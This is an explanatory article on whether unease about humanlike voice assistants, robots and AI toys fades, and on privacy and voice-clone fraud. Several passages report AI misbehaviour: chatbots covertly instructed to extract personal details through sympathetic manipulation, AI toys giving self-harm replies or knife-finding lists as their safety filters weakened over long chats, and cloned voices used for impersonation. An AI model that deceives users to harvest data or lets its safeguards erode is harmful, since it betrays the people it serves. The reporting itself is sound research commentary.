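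Psychologists distinguish two effects of repetition. In the mere exposure effect, people come to like a neutral thing more just because they keep encountering it, so someone indifferent to Alexa might grow fond of it. In affective habituation, a strong reaction, good or bad, weakens with repetition, so someone horrified by Alexa might end up only mildly bothered. But repetition can also make a bad reaction worse. Złotowski and colleagues cite research in which people who initially disliked someone disliked them more as they got to know them.

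Average unease in a survey can also fall when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 100 households rate how creepy their new speaker is from 1 to 5. Eighty rate it 2 and twenty rate it 5, so the average is 2.6. The twenty then give their speakers away. Three months later, the remaining owners give an average of 2.0, although none of them feels any differently. To distinguish this drop-out from habituation, in which people become less uneasy over time, researchers have to ask the same people each time, including those who have stopped using the device.

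### Three job interviews with an android

Złotowski and colleagues tested whether an android would stay eerie after people had interacted with it in person. They recruited 60 Japanese students but lost the data from two. Each student had three conversations with one of two robots. One was Geminoid HI-2, a copy of a real man that can pass for human for several seconds. The other was Robovie R2, which has a head and hands but looks like a machine. To make the android seem uncanny, the researchers gave it jerky movements and a synthetic, childlike voice. Robovie had the same voice and moved in much the same way.

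The students played job applicants and had to persuade the robot to hire them. The robot was friendly or unfriendly, depending on the group. The students rated it behind a folding screen so that they didn't have to do so in front of the robot.

Repeating the conversation made each robot seem less eerie to the students. How much they liked a robot depended mainly on whether it was friendly, especially with Robovie. People can therefore stop finding a robot eerie without coming to like it.

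Perugia, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2021), in *I Can See it in Your Eyes*, left several days between meetings. They used Furhat, the robot with the projected face. In each of three sessions, people chatted with Furhat, played a geography game with it and then chatted again. The ratings of the 43 people in the analysis changed as follows:

| Average rating | First session | Second session | Third session |
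|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort | 2.02 | 1.77 | 1.64 |
| Perceived threat | 1.87 | 1.77 | 1.67 |
| Likability | 3.16 | 3.35 | 3.32 |

The drops in discomfort and threat were statistically significant, but the change in liking was not. About two thirds of the drop in discomfort came between the first and second sessions.

Perugia and colleagues point out that people may answer a questionnaire differently the third time because they remember it or are tired of it, so they also had participants wear eye-tracking glasses. People who looked at the robot less during the chats tended to feel more uncomfortable with it, although gaze explained only about 5 per cent of the differences in discomfort. In the first session, participants looked at Furhat for 73 per cent of the chat before the game and only 58 per cent of the one after it. By the third session, the figures were 69 and 68 per cent. The researchers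 suggest that people had got used to the robot.

Drop-out probably doesn't explain either result, because both teams compared the same people's ratings from one meeting to the next. But Furhat was never very disturbing. Average discomfort was almost identical whether its face was humanlike, mechanical or a blend of the two, although the blend was expected to cause the most. The experiment therefore shows mild discomfort decreasing over repeated laboratory sessions, with no contact with the robot between sessions.

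### A week with Eilik

In *Reflecting, Evoking, and Reshaping Connection*, Li and Xu (2026) gave each of twenty students a robot called Eilik to keep at home for seven days. The students were aged 18 to 25, and fifteen were women. Eilik is a desktop robot about five inches tall, with two arms and a screen for a face, and it can speak a few short phrases. The students wrote diary entries on the second, fourth and sixth days, and Li and Xu then interviewed each of them for 45 minutes to an hour.

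Left alone, Eilik hums, sneezes, glances around and sometimes jerks its arms as if startled. The students mostly described it as company or entertainment, which suggests that unrequested behaviour is not creepy in itself. One called it her "body double" and said it was like having somebody in the room. Another found its expressive manner comforting when she was lonely.

Li and Xu don't report anyone feeling awkward around Eilik. Some students found it easier to be around than people. One liked not having to make herself "presentable", and others vented their frustrations to it because it had no feelings to hurt.

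The main complaint was boredom. Most students lost interest during the week as they learned what Eilik would do, and a few forgot it was there. Some enjoyed it again when they showed it to friends. One student valued the repetition and compared Eilik to a comfort movie.

If creepiness depends on uncertainty, a robot predictable enough to be boring is unlikely to be creepy. But Li and Xu did not measure eeriness, so their study can't show that any unease faded, and Eilik may not have unsettled anyone on the first day. The students had volunteered, received a $40 gift card and knew they would soon return the robot. People who find such robots creepy may never have signed up.

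An assistant like Alexa+ may not become as familiar as Eilik, which has a fixed set of reactions. Software that composes new sentences can still surprise its owner after a year.

### Do older people prefer a companion that doesn't seem human?

Companies often aim talking companions at older people, who prefer ones that don't pretend to be human, according to an October 2026 article in Asian Scientist (*Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human*). The article is based on *Factors influencing older adults' intention to use social chatbots*, a paper by a team led by the psychologist Yow Wei Quin at the Singapore University of Technology and Design.

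The team invited 140 people aged 60 to 89 to try Ami Chat, a voice chatbot. Its cartoon avatar is a warm-hearted Singaporean woman who replies in short, colloquial phrases. Participants then rated, among other things, how human and genuine the chatbot seemed and how much the exchange was like talking to a friend. They were also asked whether they intended to use such a chatbot in daily life.

Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’* reports that people who found Ami Chat more human were less inclined to use it once the researchers had accounted for how close the interaction felt. The October article leaves out that condition. The result compares people who felt equally close to the chatbot, so it doesn't show that those who found it more human were less inclined to use it overall. They may also have felt closer to it, and people who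 felt closer were more inclined to use it.

An earlier study from the same team, *Older Adults’ Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents* (Sou, Lau and colleagues, 2025), shows how much this can matter. In it, 32 older people talked to Ami Chat for about 20 minutes. In the statistical model of how keen they were, human-likeness had a coefficient of −0.65 and the closeness of the interaction had one of +1.30. Such coefficients are normally in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's ratings vary. If someone rates human-likeness one standard deviation above average, the predicted keenness falls by 0.65. If they also rate closeness half a standard deviation above average, it rises by the same amount (0.5 × 1.30), and the two effects cancel out. If they feel closer still, the model predicts that they will be keener than average.

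Both studies gave everyone the same chatbot, a cartoon woman, so the researchers compared opinions of that chatbot rather than reactions to more and less human versions. Rüth and Eifler (2026) varied how human a social chatbot looked, and potential users were slightly more willing to use the more human versions. The people over 60 who rated pictures of robot faces for Tu and colleagues also preferred the more human ones.

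Yow concludes, more cautiously than the headline, that people may want chatbots that interact well but don't "pretend to be people". That may be true, but the team measured intention to use the chatbot, and people can turn one down for many reasons besides finding it creepy. Each participant also had only one session, as the team acknowledges, so the study captured first impressions, which may not last. The researchers plan to follow older people using the chatbot in everyday life over a longer period.

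### An animal instead of a person

Designers can avoid making a robot look almost human by modelling it on an animal. In May 2026 Colin Angle, the former head of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, unveiled a prototype called Familiar. According to *The AI experts behind this adorable robot* (Banino, 2026), it is furry and freckled, has no screen, and should go on sale in 2027. Its makers say it will learn its owners' routines and moods, nuzzle them when they are stressed, and invite them to get up if they have been sitting too long. There are no results from users yet to support these claims.

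An animal's body should at least avoid the eeriness of an almost-human face. But Familiar has to monitor people to notice that someone has been sitting still for an hour, and it then acts without being asked. People complain about both in voice assistants. They accept both from a dog and might accept them from a furry robot, although a dog doesn't gather data. Ira Renfrew, one of the company's founders, says it has no business model that profits from the time people spend with Familiar. That might reassure someone who fears becoming hooked on the robot, but it leaves unclear what happens to the information the robot collects.

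Familiar's designers also have to balance boredom against surprise. Eilik became dull because it never changed, so a robot whose personality develops may hold people's interest longer. But it will also be harder to predict, and people may take longer to feel at ease with it.

### The rabbit that talked about killing

In November 2026 the BBC tested My Baby Bunny, a £75 soft toy with a built-in chatbot, marketed for children as young as three. A reporter asked how babies are made, and the toy gave a sensible answer. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that when she later asked it to define the word "sexual", it replied, "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. I can't help with killing you." It urged her to ring for emergency help and keep away from anything dangerous. The toy apologised after she pointed out that she had never mentioned self-harm.

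Gach (2026), *AI Stuffy Says ‘I Can’t Help With Killing You’ Completely Unprompted*, describes a toy rabbit that seems to have misheard a question. Nobody had mentioned killing, but the headline is a little misleading because the toy was answering someone. Amazon gave much the same explanation for Alexa's laughter in 2018, but a toy that composes its own replies can turn a misheard word into a short speech about suicide. The BBC could not find out who made the rabbit, so nobody could explain what had gone wrong.

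The rabbit's friendly body did not make its speech more predictable. The body may have made the reply more disturbing, since people expect gentler remarks from a rabbit than from a loudspeaker, but nobody has tested the same sentence with both.

The BBC also had families try My Baby Bunny and another toy, Grem, at home. The children heard nothing dangerous, according to the Hungarian article *„Nem tudok segíteni a megölésedben”* (Ancsy, 2026), but their parents were disappointed because Grem talked too much and the rabbit was slow to respond. But in January 2026 Common Sense Media (2026), an organisation that rates products for families, judged 27 per cent of the replies in its own tests of AI toys inappropriate for children. A family could get used to a toy and still get rid of it after one such reply.

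Long conversations may make such replies more likely. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven AI toys and found that the safety filters in two of them, a panda and another rabbit, became less reliable as the conversation went on. The panda gave the testers a ten-point list of places to find knives in a house. Getting used to something normally depends on it behaving consistently, and these toys' behavior could change within one conversation.

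A toy's harmless reply can also feel out of place. The Week's *Why AI-powered toys are ringing alarm bells* reports on a University of Cambridge study of a toy called Gabbo, which talked over children. When a five-year-old told it "I love you", it answered with a reminder to follow the guidelines.

In Schoolbag's *I used an AI toy with my child*, a father in Singapore describes telling a cheap toy that he was tired of its vocabulary test. It encouraged him, asked about his day and told him jokes. He found it "both scary and amazing" that it spoke to him like a friend. His wife was against giving it to their son, but he later let the boy try it under supervision.

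### Getting used to it, or getting rid of it

People who have kept a robot for years are limited evidence that unease fades, because they are the people least likely to have found it unbearable. Li and Xu mention a study of four long-term users of Pepper, a humanoid robot, who had become emotionally attached to it. They also mention bloggers who bonded with Pleo, a robot dinosaur, by making up stories about it. In another study of Pleo, people expected more than the robot could do, and companionship never developed.

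*Predicting Older Adults’ Characteristics Using SARs Through Conversational Interaction* (2025) reports that 40.8 per cent of its 191 participants, all aged 65 or over, actively interacted with a socially assistive robot, a type meant to help people through conversation and company. This figure is more useful than a maker's count of how often owners talk to a robot such as ElliQ, a well-known table-top device for older people that starts conversations by itself, because that count would mostly reflect the people who enjoy it. About 113 participants in the study did not actively interact with the robot. Some may have been bored, ill, confused by the controls or uneasy, but we can't tell from the percentage how many there were of each.

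Owning a robot doesn't prove that someone is comfortable with it. Some American states subsidise companion robots through public health-care programmes, according to *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026). A person who paid little or nothing for a robot may keep it long after they stop talking to it.

The evidence for smart speakers is weaker still. In Phinnemore's study, users found the ordinary assistant less creepy than non-users did, but they may have got used to such devices or may never have minded them. Pradhan and colleagues followed seven older people with Echo Dots for three weeks but did not measure unease. Even when people get used to a speaker, the comfort does not necessarily last. The family who unplugged all their Alexa devices in June 2026 had presumably been comfortable enough to use one at bedtime, until it started making guttural noises.

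The repeated meetings with robots are the best evidence that unease fades, and they suggest that someone who finds a new robot odd should try it again before returning it. That advice works less well for someone worried about being recorded. A speaker's microphones are just as sensitive after three years, and by then the company may hold far more information about the household. Clara Xie, a doctoral student at the University of Calgary, is working with older people on what should happen to a companion robot and everything it has recorded when its owner dies.

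## Does a more comforting assistant make people less careful?

A speaker's microphones stay live after its owner grows comfortable with it. That comfort probably makes some owners less careful, though the evidence is indirect. In one survey, people who enjoyed their voice assistant more thought it posed less of a security risk. In an experiment, people told a sympathetic chatbot about themselves and reported no discomfort, although it was secretly collecting their details. Neither study shows whether a warmer voice would make people less careful, because the survey measured only opinions and the chatbot communicated in text.

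### Is the unease an obstacle or a warning?

People who want others to use voice assistants tend to see unease as an obstacle. An assistant can help someone who can't easily reach a light switch or read a small screen, and it seems a pity if a flat voice puts them off. Calahorra-Candao (2024), in *Navigating the new era of commerce*, discusses research on how humanlike assistants affect people's sense of safety, which the researchers treat as a step towards shopping by voice. Calahorra-Candao adds that assistants should not overstep privacy boundaries.

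The opposing view is that unease can be a reasonable response to data collection, manipulation or impersonation, and that a charming voice may remove it without changing what the company does. In *All Too Human?*, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind accept that the effects of humanlike AI are often benign, but warn that users may form emotional connections to it and rely on it too much, in ways that undermine their privacy and autonomy.

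These views conflict less than they seem to, because people can be uneasy for good reasons or bad ones. Someone could sensibly want Amazon to fix the laugh and also want owners to stay wary about recordings. The views do conflict over designs that make people feel better whether or not they had good reason to be uneasy.

### The Kansas survey

The University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*, published in October 2026, describes a survey of 277 voice assistant users. Andrew Chen, a business professor, and his team found that people enjoyed an assistant more when it seemed more human. Those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk in it and were less inclined to stop using it. Seeming human did not directly lower the perceived risk, but did so mainly by making the assistant more enjoyable.

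Chen's explanation is that users can't easily judge what is going on inside the technology, so they go by how it makes them feel. With a friendlier voice, he says, "you also tend to trust it and forget about the security risk."

The team used structural equation modelling, in which researchers draw a diagram of what they think causes what, then use the survey answers to estimate how strong each link would be. The estimates can't show that the links run in the right direction. Someone may enjoy Alexa more because she already believes it is secure, and her answers would look the same as if her enjoyment had led to that belief.

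Chen also reports that the effect was quadratic, with perceived risk falling faster as people became more comfortable. To use made-up numbers, going from 3 to 4 on a comfort scale might lower perceived risk by 0.1, and going from 4 to 5 by 0.3. If he is right, making an already pleasant assistant more pleasant affects people's judgement more than improving an unpleasant one. But the university's article gives no effect sizes, so the whole effect could be small.

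The survey doesn't fully support the headline. Users who think a risk is small may still guard against it, for example by switching off the microphones at night out of habit. Everyone in the survey also already used an assistant. The people most troubled by assistants had presumably never bought one, so the survey can't show whether a friendlier voice would change their minds.

### Feeling safer and being safer

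The security risk from a smart speaker depends on things like what it records, how long the company keeps the recordings and who can get hold of them. Suppose a software update gives a speaker a warmer voice overnight, and its owner lowers her rating of the risk from 4 out of 5 to 2. The microphones and the stored recordings haven't changed. If she now feels comfortable enough to discuss her medical results in front of the speaker, the risk has gone up.

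If the company protects its recordings well, 4 may have been too high, and the voice has moved her rating closer to the truth by accident. But the same voice would have reassured her just as much if the company were careless, so her feelings can't help her tell how careful it is.

### Do people tell a friendlier assistant more?

In a University of Waterloo study, 20 people built avatars for Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri. The university's *New study finds that people are too trusting of virtual assistants* (2020) states that people tend to share more with assistants because they give them personalities and faces. Edward Lank, one of the researchers, was more cautious, saying that this "could result in them revealing information" they would otherwise keep to themselves. CTV News told readers they would share more data the more personable an assistant seemed.

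As the University of Waterloo describes it, the study did not measure how much participants disclosed, and it had no comparison group of people who thought of Alexa as just a device. Lank's concern is reasonable, but the study doesn't show that people who picture Alexa as a woman with wavy hair tell it more.

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) had 502 people each chat in writing with one chatbot. Some chatbots were ordinary, while others had hidden instructions to collect personal details. Some of those with hidden instructions asked rather bluntly, and others were sympathetic and reassuring.

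The sympathetic chatbots obtained significantly more personal information than the ordinary ones, yet people trusted them about as much, and nobody reported discomfort with them. The blunt chatbots obtained the most, but people noticed what they were doing. In about a third of conversations with the bluntest kind, participants objected to the questions or seemed uncomfortable, and one felt "like I was being interrogated". Some gave false names. The researchers confirmed that 40 participants had given false details, of whom 33 had talked to a blunt chatbot and four to a sympathetic one.

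Unease therefore gave people some protection. They still answered, but it led some of them to lie. The sympathetic chatbots didn't cause this unease.

The comparison with the ordinary chatbots is a little unfair, because those rarely asked anything personal. The blunt chatbots are a better comparison, because they asked about as often as the sympathetic ones. The sympathetic chatbots obtained less information than the blunt ones, but apparently more of it was true. Warmth may not be the whole reason, because the sympathetic chatbots also kept to the subject, while a blunt one might respond to a question about changing jobs by asking for the user's name and age. The chatbots communicated only in text, so the experiment can't show whether a kind voice would have drawn out more information.

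What people use a smart speaker for may matter as much as how human it seems. The University of Florida's *Smart Speakers Require Smart Management* describes research in which people saw a greater threat to their privacy when they used a speaker for shopping or checking their finances. People who used one to relax could come to feel they were with a social being, and this attachment could keep them from looking for ways to protect their privacy. But the same research suggests that people who see a device as more humanlike also revisit and adjust what they are willing to reveal, as they do when talking face to face, so a humanlike assistant may sometimes make its owner more guarded.

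People don't always do what an assistant they like recommends. Research from Georgia Tech suggests that people like personable AI more but are more likely to obey AI that sounds robotic. *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a thesis from Lund University, found that trust may depend more on how well an assistant performs than on how human it seems. In the misinformation experiment that NJIT described, people enjoyed assistants that resembled them but were more critical of what they heard.

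### When the caller sounds human

The danger is different on the telephone, where the listener may not know that the voice is a machine's, which is why Croucher calls the old robotic voice a safety feature. He grants that a lifelike voice could help an elderly person who calls a health line, but expects the same warmth to make her less wary when a criminal uses it.

A robotic voice limited how much of the work a fraudster could hand over to a machine, though it was never much protection in itself, since a human fraudster has always sounded human. Croucher cites a 2012 paper by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research on why email scammers tell absurd stories about Nigerian princes. Answering each reply takes time, so scammers do better if they put off everyone except the most gullible at the start. Software that can hold any number of conversations removes that constraint, so scammers can try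 a plausible story on everybody.

Cloning also lets a fraudster sound like a particular person. Croucher writes that in 2025 an impostor used an AI imitation of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, to contact three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails, but Croucher expects the next impostor to be able to hold a conversation.

Barrington and colleagues tested how well such imitations work by playing 304 people pairs of clips and asking whether both came from the same speaker. They didn't mention that some voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same voice, listeners judged them to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time. They rarely confused two different people, even though the researchers had chosen pairs with similar voices. But the clips averaged only about five seconds, and the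 listeners were hearing strangers. A mother might do better with her own son's voice, although she would have less chance to listen calmly if the caller claimed to have been in a car crash.

The recorded losses from cloned voices are fairly small so far. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025. Investment fraud caused $632 million of the losses. Calls in which a cloned voice imitated a relative in trouble caused more than $5 million, under one per cent of the total.

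The true figure is probably higher. The FBI counted a complaint as AI-related only if the victim mentioned AI, so it missed victims who never realised the voice was artificial. This method will miss more cases as voice clones improve. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) therefore treats the $893 million as a minimum. The FTC (2026), the American consumer protection agency, put reported losses to all impostor scams in 2025 at $3.5 billion, nearly three times the 2020 figure. That total includes human impostors, so it can't show how much lifelike voices contributed.

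### Why unease is a poor alarm

In the cases described so far, unease was often a poor warning because it wasn't stronger when the danger was greater. Owners unplugged their speakers in 2018 because of a harmless laugh, and listeners in Linz found a distorted voice eerier than a real one reading the same harmless text. But a chatbot that was secretly collecting personal details made nobody uncomfortable.

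McAndrew and Koehnke's theory allows for many false alarms, but a warning that is often false is useful only if it rarely misses a real danger. Unease about voices seems to miss the most important dangers, because a skilled deceiver takes care not to seem odd. An owner who unplugged an Echo because it laughed also happened to stop it from recording.

Training may help people recognise artificial voices. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that after brief training, listeners' brains responded differently to artificial and human voices, but the listeners still couldn't tell them apart. The researchers hope that better training will help people use these differences. Lavan and colleagues found that listeners leaned towards calling voice clones human, which tends to help fraudsters who use them.

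Unease can still be a useful warning. The people who gave the blunt chatbots false names had noticed a real problem, but they noticed it because the questions were rude or irrelevant. A company that wanted the same information could ask more politely.

### Fixing the cause or the impression

Designers can change what an assistant does or only how it comes across. None of the remedies below solves every problem:

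| Remedy | Limits recording? | Prevents surprises? | Helps against fraudulent calls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A switch that cuts off the microphones | Yes, while they are off | Partly, since the device can't mishear anyone | No |
| Predictable behaviour | No | Yes | No |
| Disclosure that the speaker is a machine | No | No | Only if the caller complies |
| A warmer voice | No | No | No |
| A cute body | No | No | No |

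Raff's non-users wanted, among other things, a physical mute switch, which works whether or not anyone feels uneasy. It helps most if it disconnects the microphones, because with software muting the owner has to trust the company that the microphones are off. But a speaker with its microphones off can't hear its wake word, so owners have to choose between privacy and the main feature they bought it for.

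Predictable behaviour can make a voice assistant less unsettling, but it can also distract people from concerns about privacy. Someone who relaxes because her speaker has worked normally for a year may be right not to expect strange noises, but she has learned nothing from this about what happens to her recordings.

Schneier and Raghavan (2025), in *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, think it isn't enough for an assistant to say that it is a machine, because people need to recognise artificial speech from even a second of audio, in any language. They propose that companies put every artificial voice through a ring modulator, a device that multiplies the sound by a steady low tone. Television producers used one in the 1960s for the voices of the Daleks in *Doctor Who*. Schneier and Raghavan suggest a tone of 30 to 80 hertz, mixed in at a strength of at least 20 per cent, which would leave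 the words easy to understand.

They concede that scammers won't comply, but argue that most artificial speech will come from large companies that could. The proposal could backfire, though. If all legitimate artificial voices sounded robotic, people might assume that any natural voice was human, which would make a fraudster's cloned voice more convincing.

The proposal would probably also make assistants creepier, because a ring modulator produces a sound similar to the metallic echo that the Linz listeners found eeriest. A voice that is honest about being artificial may therefore be less comfortable to hear, which gives companies an obvious reason to avoid it. LSE's *Should we trust the voice of AI?* describes commercial pressure against such disclosures. It also quotes a researcher, Dr Schmitt, who says that people give credibility to a polished voice "even if we know the voice belongs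 to a machine". If she is right, disclosure corrects a false belief about who is speaking but leaves much of the voice's influence in place.

A pleasant voice or a cute body is fine in itself. People listen to these devices every day, so if they have a good microphone switch, they may as well enjoy the voice. The problem is when a company offers a pleasant voice instead of a switch, because people may stop complaining even though the microphones are still on.

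Croucher thinks the FBI's advice to listen for odd tone and word choice in fraudulent calls is becoming less useful, since models like Dessa can get both right. He prefers the FBI's other suggestion, that families agree on a secret word. A daughter can ask for the word even if her father sounds natural and nothing feels wrong.
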